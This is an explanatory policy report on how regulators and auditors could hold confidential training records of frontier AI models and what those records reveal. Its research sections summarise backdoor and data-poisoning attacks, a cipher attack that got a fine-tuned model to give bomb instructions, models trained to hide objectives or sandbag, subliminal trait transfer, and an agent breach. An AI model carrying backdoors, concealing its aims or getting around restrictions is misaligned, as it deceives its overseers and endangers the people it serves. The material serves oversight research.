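# How regulators and auditors can hold confidential information about frontier AI training

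## What training composition is and who can see it now

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make them by training very large neural networks on text, source code, images, audio and video, and the choice of material shapes the finished model's knowledge and abilities. Training composition is the full set of these choices: the data sources, their proportions, the filtering, the synthetic data, the outputs of other models, and the order of the training stages. Training records are the documents, logs and datasets that someone could later use to establish a model's training composition.

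Developers used to publish more about the composition of their training data. *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), an analysis by the European digital-policy group Open Future, reports that OpenAI gave the exact mix for GPT-3 in 2020 but nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023, and attributes the change to growing competition. A regulator or auditor could in principle see this information without making it public, if the developer trusts the promise to keep it secret. Any body that receives or inspects training records on those terms acts as their custodian.

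### From raw data to finished model

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The developer decides which sources to use and how heavily to weight each, so a source's share of the training can differ from its share of the available text. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, filtered web pages supplied about 82 per cent of the available tokens but only 60 per cent of those used in training. Wikipedia supplied well under 1 per cent of the available tokens but 3 per cent of those used in training, because the developers trained the model on it more than three times.

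Developers filter the data before training begins. They remove duplicates, score pages with a quality classifier and discard those below a threshold. They may also remove whole subjects, such as the parts of virology that could help someone build a weapon.

Many developers then add a shorter stage, often called mid-training, that increases the share of mathematics, code and other material they rate highly. In post-training, the next stage, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a person or program scores the attempts. By this point the "data" is largely a collection of tasks and grading rules. Hired specialists create some of it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, describes working with experienced professionals to create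 data that represents real knowledge work.

Synthetic data, which is material generated by an AI model, can enter at any stage. Distillation is the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs to pass on the stronger model's abilities. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, along with unnamed specialised internal and third-party models.

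### Who would want which line

Here is a composition record for an imaginary model, with invented figures. The right-hand columns show who outside the company would find each line useful.

| Line in the record | Competitor | Copyright holder | Safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training mix: 52% web pages, 18% code, 7% books and journals, 23% synthetic text | Yes | Some | Some |
| Web domains crawled, ranked by volume | Some | Yes | No |
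| Books: 60% licensed, 40% from a bulk download of unclear origin | No | Yes | No |
| Quality filter keeps the best 12% of crawled pages | Yes | No | No |
| Virology filter removes 0.4% of documents; a sample check suggests it misses one relevant document in twenty | No | No | Yes |
| Final 6% of tokens shift to half mathematics and code | Yes | No | No |
| 200,000 fine-tuning examples written by another company's model | Yes | No | Yes |
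| 300,000 reinforcement learning tasks: 40% software, 4% finding security flaws | Yes | No | Yes |

Copyright holders mostly want names. A publisher needs to know whether the developer crawled its site, and the ratio of web text to code is of little use to it. A competitor can guess most of the names and wants the numbers: the mix, the filter threshold, the timing of the late shift. (A start-up is a partial exception, since Open Future expects new entrants to benefit from learning which sources are worth licensing.)

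Regulators are mainly interested in dangerous abilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outside assessors would benefit from knowing what share of the data is dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful ends, and how much of it got past the filters. Some of this information has little commercial value. But the reinforcement learning tasks are very valuable, and a regulator worried about hacking ability would want them as much as a competitor would. Redacting everything a competitor could use would therefore leave the regulator with an incomplete record.

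### Why the mix can be a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. US law uses much the same definition. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, writes that training data could qualify, as could a company's knowledge of what does not work.

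*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, compares the selection and processing of training data to a "secret recipe". The comparison is apt because a recipe can be secret even when every ingredient is sold in shops. The Directive covers this case, since it treats information as secret if outsiders do not generally know the "precise configuration and assembly of its components".

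Open Future objects that publicly downloadable datasets and open-source cleaning tools are not secret, and that a rival would gain little from a high-level account of composition. These objections hold for names and coarse summaries, but not for the exact proportions, which a developer finds by running many expensive experiments. A harder problem is that companies can claim trade secrecy too broadly. As Hattingh observes, courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, and until then a company has every incentive to claim anything that might qualify.

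### Four levels of disclosure

Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a lawyer's critique of the AI Act, criticizes the Act for blurring the line between publication and confidential disclosure to an authority. It helps to keep the two separate and to divide confidential disclosure further, which gives four levels of disclosure.

Anyone, including competitors, can read a public summary, so it will be coarse, and readers have to take the developer's word for it. A confidential document can contain the proportions and the filter results because only the custodian reads it, but it is still the developer's own account. When inspecting records, the custodian's staff look at the logs and query the datasets at the developer's premises or on its systems, and can compare what they find with what the developer wrote. Transferring the dataset gives the most access, because the custodian holds a copy and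 can run any test without asking the developer.

It can also lose that copy. At roughly four characters a token, ten trillion tokens of text come to about forty terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

### What European law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act operates at the first two levels. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation and supply it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. For data, this includes its type and provenance, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, the number of data points and their main characteristics, and the methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias. The provider must also explain its key design choices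 in training. The list does not name mixing proportions, though it would be hard to explain those choices properly without them. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the models pose systemic risk.

They do not escape Article 53(1)(d), which obliges every provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content on a template from the AI Office. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how much detail is enough. The summary covers all stages from pre-training to fine-tuning. Providers must:

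- name each large public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3 per cent of the public data they used in that medium
- list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they crawled, by volume of content (smaller companies list fewer)
- name any model on the market that they used to generate synthetic data.

Providers need only state whether they used commercially licensed data and the type of medium. They report total size by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box for text covers one billion to ten trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range.

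The Commission explicitly says that providers need not reveal the exact mix, and it cites trade secrets as its reason for limiting the detail it requires on how they curate data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* calls the resulting template watered down, since the group had proposed precise figures for size and composition. The template discloses the lines of the invented record that matter to copyright holders, but it keeps private nearly all of those that matter to competitors and omits those that matter to regulators.

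### What California requires

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires only public disclosure. Anyone who develops a generative AI system for public use must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets under twelve headings, which Goodwin reproduces. The headings include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (ranges are acceptable), whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, what cleaning it did and why, and whether it used synthetic data. Developers again do not have to disclose the proportions of their data mix.

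The statute does not define "high-level". OpenAI and Anthropic, among the first companies to respond, addressed the required items in general categories and did not identify any specific dataset. On intellectual property, OpenAI said that some of its data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain. xAI instead went to court, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets.

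### How far developers have complied

The European duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a study supported by Mozilla, reports a January 2026 search that found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search did find four from smaller or open developers, and a similar-looking file that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model.

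They scored these five documents on 242 checks, each worth nothing, half or full marks, and weighted the checks by importance. They then gave each document two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people trying to enforce their rights. The Swiss public model Apertus ranked highest, with an A and an A+. Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft answered the template's question about crawled data with a sentence about following all relevant privacy laws.

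Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can fill in the form, rich companies can too. This is hard to dispute as a point about effort. But open projects have little to hide, so their ease with the form doesn't show how much disclosing a domain list would harm a company that treats its sources as confidential.

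OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have one but do not. Those 46 include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6.

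The largest developers now mostly publish something, but what they publish is mediocre. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, most of Anthropic's models received a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro received a C+ and a C. Only small or open developers received an A for transparency.

The low marks reflect specific gaps in what providers disclosed. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for a list, and that most cited Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version. OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra has both gaps. Its entry for domain names gives only kinds of site, such as "region-specific portals". The template also offers a yes or no choice on whether the provider has signed commercial licences with rightsholders, but OpenAI added a third box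 marked "Other" and ticked that.

The grades measure only how well a provider completed the form, and Blankvoort and colleagues counted its optional fields as compulsory. Bria, an image-generation company, earned high marks partly because it trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Even a summary with perfect marks could omit every proportion in the data mix. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) makes the related criticism of both the European and Californian rules that a list of contents does not show the practices and reasons behind a dataset.

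The AI Office can ask for more information than the public sees. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What outside assessors get

Developers also let a few outside organisations test models for dangerous capabilities. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to give these assessors "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

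At Access Level 1, the assessor can query the model, including with safeguards switched off, but cannot examine its internal workings. Access Level 2 adds the probabilities behind each output and the ability to fine-tune the model. Access Level 3 gives full access to the model's internal workings.

| | Training data the assessor learns about |
|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training |
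| Access Level 2 | The same |
| Access Level 3 | Detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the developer curated them and what safety precautions it took |

Access Level 2, the middle row, gives assessors no more information about training data than Level 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Charnock and colleagues describe an intermediate package that would disclose the proportion of dual-use material, estimates of how much got past the filters, and its prevalence by language. They leave it out of Level 2 because that level is supposed to describe the current state of the art, and no frontier company appears to have told assessors more about its data than Level 1 provides. An assessor at Level 2 could retrain the model to bring out hidden knowledge of virology and still not know how much virology was in the training data. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage the risks of the intermediate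 package. They also acknowledge that they worked from public information, so companies may share more in private.

Even with better data, an assessor would have limited time to use it. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but two of the outside teams that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had less than a week, too little time to make much use of a detailed breakdown.

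## What an overseer learns from private training records

An overseer can learn a lot about a model without seeing its training records by questioning it, setting it tasks and trying to trick it. With deeper access, the overseer can also retrain the model or examine its internal workings. These tests reveal much less about how the developer trained the model than the records would, so a regulator that also wants the records should be able to explain what they add.

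Private training records sometimes add very little to what testing a model reveals, but more often they help a tester decide what to try. A few questions are about what a developer did rather than how the model behaves, such as whether the developer trained it on a rival's outputs. Testing the finished model can provide only hints about the answers to these questions.

### How much the data helps a tester

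The most direct measurement of what an overseer learns from training records comes from a related problem, detecting malicious fine-tuning. AI companies let customers fine-tune their models through an online service, and a malicious customer can use the service to remove a model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, thirteen fine-tuned models, eight malicious and five harmless, and varied what information it could see. The auditor rated each model's risk from 0 to 10 and repeated each audit 20 times.

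| What the auditor could use | Score (0.5 is guessing) | Attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data alone | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Questions, data, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

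The score is the probability that a malicious model gets a higher risk rating than a harmless one. Reading the training data worked much better than questioning the model, because many malicious models misbehave only when prompted in a particular way. One attack taught a model a cipher, and the model gave harmful answers only to questions written in it. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask how to make a bomb, and the model gave instructions.

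More access did not always help the auditor, which scored 0.788 with the data and free questioning, lower than with the data alone. Even with the best set of tools, it missed more than 40% of the attacks. It could summarise these fine-tuning datasets in full, which is much harder with trillions of tokens of pre-training text.

### Checking that hazardous material is gone

Developers who filter dangerous subjects out of training data hope that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon.

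The filter used a list of suspect terms that an AI model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. About one training document in twelve contained at least two of these terms. The stricter version of the filter deleted all such documents. A looser version sent those in the mid-training data to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

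The filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subjects when questions didn't list answers to compare, and their general abilities showed no visible decline. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related material intended to restore the knowledge. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

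Even without training records, an overseer with permission to fine-tune a model can test whether harmful knowledge is missing or only suppressed. On ordinary questions, the filtered models performed about as well as models with "circuit breaking", a later treatment that scrambles the processing of harmful material. After fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

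It is harder to tell from tests how much knowledge the filter kept out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might recover more than theirs did. The standard multiple-choice benchmark was also easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, while guessing would score 25. Training records would show which subjects the filter covered, how much it removed and how often it missed material it should have caught. Several frontier developers had said they filtered their pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

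A confidential document could supply those details, and an inspector could check them against the data. Reading training documents at random would be a poor check, because if one in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The inspector would do better to search the data for its own list of terms, or to read documents that only just passed the filter.

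Even a perfectly clean dataset would not prove the model safe. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it, and no defence they tried withstood such prompts combined with fine-tuning. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language.

### Searching for test questions and poisoned documents

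A benchmark score is poor evidence of a model's ability if the training data contained the questions and answers. Developers can check by searching the data for long strings of words from the test. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 describes such a search. It also reports that a bug had left some overlapping text in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. An outsider would have struggled to discover the remaining overlap.

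A developer could also train a model to behave well on a safety test's published prompts and nowhere else. Writing new questions is often the simplest remedy. Searching the training data for test questions matters more when a regulator has to judge existing scores, such as those in a developer's own safety report. The search will miss reworded questions, which are easy to generate as synthetic data. The regulator also may not want to give the developer its unpublished test questions to search for.

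Poisoned documents are harder to find. An attacker who plants text on the web can give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that attackers had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a nearly fixed number of documents is enough.

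Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each dataset. Each planted document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, but write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion used to train the largest models.

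No description of the training mix would reveal something so small. Ordinary tests can miss it too, since the testers do not know the trigger. Even an inspector with the whole dataset would need some idea of what to look for, so the records are most useful once someone has found the trigger another way. The inspector can then search for the trigger to find the documents that contain it and, if the developer kept good records, learn where and when they were collected.

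Gibberish is a fairly mild harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. But fine-tuning data was vulnerable in the same way. Poisoned examples planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding a hundred times more clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an attacker could infiltrate them.

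### Finding hidden objectives

A model may also acquire an aim that its developer never intended. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an "auditing game" that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025 to test whether investigators could find such an aim. They trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the automated scorer that rates answers during training, and then trained it not to admit this. Four teams investigated without being told the aim, and three found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without the data failed.

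However, the game does not isolate the value of the data. As Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the successful teams had the model's weights as well as its training data, while the losing team could only query the model. The training data also included documents that described the planted behaviour, whereas a real unintended objective would probably leave only many examples that each reward it slightly.

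Later work makes a better case for testing alone. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 models and had an AI investigator look for them. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool generated many different opening passages for the model to continue as raw text, which raised success to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read the model's internal workings did less well. The investigator never had the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the data would have helped.

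But some of the best tools worked by recovering traces of the training data from the model itself. One tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation. A model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this clue. The investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts with this tool, but rarely found it by chatting with the model.

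The models that were hardest to investigate had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The investigator succeeded on these models only 22.2 per cent of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Seeing the real post-training data would probably help most in such cases.

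Outside evaluators rarely see private training records. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise in spotting models that deliberately underperform, withheld the training data from its auditors to make the setting realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues report that querying the models was not enough to identify the underperformers.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

In some cases even the full dataset would not help an inspector. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model, the "student", on the numbers. The student tended to acquire the trait, while a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait did not.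 The effect also appeared with computer code and written reasoning, and it transmitted misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences.

The OpenAI fine-tuning service behind the main results is no longer available, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the number experiment on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Each student learned from 10,000 sequences. In one striking case, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers, against 0.06 per cent for the control. A simple classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

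An inspector who read every line of such a dataset would see only numbers. Knowing which model generated them would be far more useful, and a one-page summary could include that.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. One of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested barely showed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also produced the effect by fine-tuning all of a small model's parameters.

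Tang and colleagues then varied how closely the teacher and student models were related. When both were copies of the same small model from the Pythia family, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, the figures fell to 14 per cent and 2.5 points. Numbers therefore transfer traits mainly between closely related models. Ordinary prose may transfer them more widely, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between different architectures through natural language.

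Removing suspicious content from training data does not seem to reliably prevent one model from passing a bias to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models were trained on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that preferred dolphins. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. The paper suggests that overseers may do better to track where data came from and test the model that generated it.

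Overseers may also need to see the training data of a model's teacher. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences differed widely in how strongly they passed them on, depending on where the preference appeared in the teacher's training documents. They conclude that an overseer has to examine the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour.

### What several developers' records reveal together

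An overseer cannot tell from one developer's records whether a rival hired the same data contractor or started from the same parent model. Such overlap matters because companies and regulators often use one model to check another, assuming that the two models will make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

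Shared errors are therefore weak evidence of shared origins. Two good models might make the same mistake because they were trained on the same data, because one learned from the other, or because the question was misleading. In an extreme case, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the roughly 3,000 questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the models. Someone with both companies' records could probably find out in an afternoon why the models agreed so often.

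If a developer discloses which models' outputs it trained on, a summary is enough to establish the link. If it denies an accusation of copying, someone has to compare the alleged source model's outputs with the documents in the developer's dataset. Neither company would want to show the other its files, but both might show them to a custodian they trusted.

A custodian with several developers' records could also check whether a poisoned web page found in one company's dataset appears in the others, and warn the companies affected. For well-known archives such as Common Crawl, a summary of the training data would be enough if it gave the archive's version. The drawback is that one institution could see the secrets of all these competing developers.

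### Investigating incidents

After an incident, investigators work backwards from the AI's behaviour to its cause. If an AI agent breaks into another company's system during a test, the logs show what it did, but the cause may lie in training, perhaps in reinforcement learning tasks that rewarded getting around restrictions. If investigators found those tasks in the training records, the developer could correct them and check its other models that had trained on them.

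The evidence for this task is thinner than for the others and comes mainly from the auditing experiments, in which training data helped investigators form hypotheses that they could then test on the model. Testing also requires access to the model. Goyal and colleagues report that the outside investigators of the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents could not query the main model involved.

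### The case for relying on tests

Opponents of handing over records can argue that regulators should care about what a model does, whatever its history, and should spend their money on better tests. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues are among the best evidence for this view, though the researchers do not go that far themselves. They treated an audit as a process that uses three resources, which are access to the model's internal workings, a number of queries, and computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors and measured how well these performed with different combinations of the three.

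The value of deeper access depended on the task. When an auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was large enough, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. But an auditor needed deeper access to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one question as its response to another. With only the model's final predictions, it did no better than guessing.

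Lie detection in large language models showed the clearest diminishing returns from greater access. Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra queries could partly make up for a lack of internal access. Detection scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, close to the 0.92 it scored with 100 transcripts and one layer. A company that refuses access to its model's internals might offer more queries instead and expose fewer secrets.

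Goyal and colleagues did not test access to training records in these experiments and leave that to future work. The "data" in their title means queries to the finished model. Outputs are, unsurprisingly, enough to measure a difference in outputs, but that result does not carry over to questions about where a model came from.

With full access and the most data, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and more transcripts sometimes lowered that average. Tests work best on faults that the tester has anticipated, and records can suggest others to test for. Still, the diminishing returns are a good reason for a regulator to request only the records relevant to a specific question instead of everything a developer has.

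### How much detail each task needs

| Task | Level of access | What the overseer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Learn which models' outputs a developer used, if it is candid | Summary | Names of source and parent models at each training stage |
| Spot sources that several developers share | Summary | Dataset names and versions, and names of data contractors |
| Check a filter for hazardous material | Inspection | Filter rules, share removed, measured miss rate and targeted samples |
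| Look for hidden objectives | Inspection | Samples of fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning tasks and grading rules |
| Investigate an incident | Inspection | Training logs and the tasks related to the behaviour |
| Find test questions | Data | A text search across every training stage |
| Trace poisoned documents | Data | A text search, with the source and date of each document |
| Resolve a disputed claim of copying | Data | Both companies' files, for comparison |

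The summaries in this table are confidential and more detailed than the public versions. For tasks that need the data, someone must search every document, but the custodian may not need its own copy because it could run the search on the developer's machines.

The table omits the exact proportions of the pre-training mix, which competitors would most like to know. An overseer might want the share of dual-use material, but none of these oversight tasks depends on whether code made up 18 or 25 per cent of the tokens. A developer could withhold those figures with little harm to oversight. However, an overseer would need the developer's reinforcement learning tasks to look for hidden objectives or explain an incident.

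## What a leak would cost and when developers disclose candidly

The reinforcement learning tasks an overseer needs are also among the things a competitor would most want. A developer deciding how candid to be with a custodian will therefore consider what it would lose if the records leaked. The loss depends on which records leak and who gets them.

### Who would gain from a leak

A rival that learned another company's data proportions, filter thresholds and late-stage data schedule could skip some of the experiments that produced them. States that want their own frontier models could use the same information. It would probably help most where computing chips are scarce, because a better training recipe gets more out of each chip.

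Someone who wants to poison a model would look at different parts of the record. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents, but an attacker still has to get those documents into the dataset. A list of crawled sites would show where to plant them, and the filter rules would show how to write them so that they pass the filter. Anyone seeking the hazardous knowledge itself would be interested in the filter's measured failures, which show what the model probably learned despite the filtering.

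A leak could give copyright holders evidence that a model was trained on their work. They can already gather some by giving the model the opening of a text, collecting many continuations and measuring how closely these match the original. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes this method, which needs only the model's text outputs, and applies it to closed OpenAI models. A leaked file list could settle whether a text was used, which these tests can only estimate. The developer would count any resulting damages as a cost of the leak, but a regulator weighing the public harm should not, because compensating an author for unlawful copying doesn't harm the public.

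### How RUSI's experts rated the risks

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the security risks of letting outsiders examine a model. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, after three online workshops in late 2025, and drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies.

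The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access, such as querying a model or reading its weights, contributes to each of a list of risks. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be significantly harder to carry out without it. Medium means the access meaningfully helps, and low means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows the ratings for training data and the main controls the paper recommends for each risk.

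| Risk | Rating | How training data contributes | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability reconstruction (building a similar model) | High | Methods, pipelines and alignment techniques are the blueprint | Divided systems, need-to-know approval, review of queries, non-compete clauses |
| Accidental exposure | High | Someone releases sensitive data by mistake | Secure enclaves, data-loss prevention tools, staff training, duty to report incidents |
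| Model manipulation | Medium | Attackers can aim poisoned data | None listed |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Knowledge of the dataset helps target attacks | Vetting, access tiers, disclosure of dangerous abilities to the developer |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Thieves obtain logins to data stores | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions, monitoring, security checks before access |
| Jailbreaks | Low | Attackers find ways around privacy protections | Time-limited testing, agreed disclosure procedures |
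| Model theft | Not applicable | | No-export environments, session logs, duty to destroy data |
| Access persistence (access that outlives its purpose) | Not applicable | | Logins that expire automatically, departure checklists |

Access to training data is the only type that the matrix rates high for capability reconstruction. Even read access to the weights is rated medium. A thief who stole the weights would have one finished model, but the training methods could also help with building the next one.

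Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in high ratings for information they want to keep secret. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. The row for training data covers everything from metadata to full datasets, so a one-page table of proportions gets the same rating as forty terabytes of text. The omission of controls against manipulation is odd, because the matrix lists targeted poisoning as a risk.

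The matrix covers independent evaluators and explicitly excludes government regulators. A regulator might hold records from a dozen competing developers for years, which would make it a more attractive target than an evaluator with one client. A regulator also gets its access from a statute instead of a contract, so the law would need equivalents of those non-compete and data-destruction clauses.

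### What a data recipe is worth

Research on data mixing gives a better sense of the value at stake than a "high" rating, which can't be converted into euros. Nearly all of this research uses small models, but *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that at the scale of modern training runs, a poor mix wastes computing power and weakens the model.

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose the data mix for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They train a "swarm" of small models, each on a different mix, and measure each model's performance. A statistical model then predicts how untested mixes will perform, and the developer picks the most promising. The method uses three small models per category of data, plus three more, or 195 for 64 categories. In a test on models with one billion parameters, the best mix needed a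 third as many training steps as "natural" proportions, which reflect how much of each category is available.

A serious competitor that stole the mix would gain less than the threefold saving, because it already has a decent mix of its own. It would gain only the difference between the two mixes and be spared the work of searching for a better one. Chen and colleagues have also published their code, so the competitor could run the search itself.

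A stolen data-mixing ratio may not work well for the company that steals it. High-quality text is scarce, so developers repeat it during training, which works well for about four passes and then brings diminishing returns. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with web pages and searched for the best ratio for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. When they estimated the ratio from a run one-sixteenth as long, they missed the right share of web pages by 85 percentage points, because the short run repeated the articles far less often. When they shrank the set of articles to match the shorter run, the error fell to 10 points. A company that copied a rival's share of books but had half as many licensed books as the rival would have a similar problem.

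That rival could also work out part of the recipe legitimately. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives a formula for calculating the best ratio from the size of the scarce dataset and the computing budget.

Good filtering may matter more than a good mix. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that combined public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training use computing power 12 times as efficiently, and newer designs 3.7 times as efficiently. The essay warns that the largest models may benefit less from better data, since they have capacity to spare for mediocre text. The datasets were public, so the result shows that data work matters but not how far ahead any company's private recipe is.

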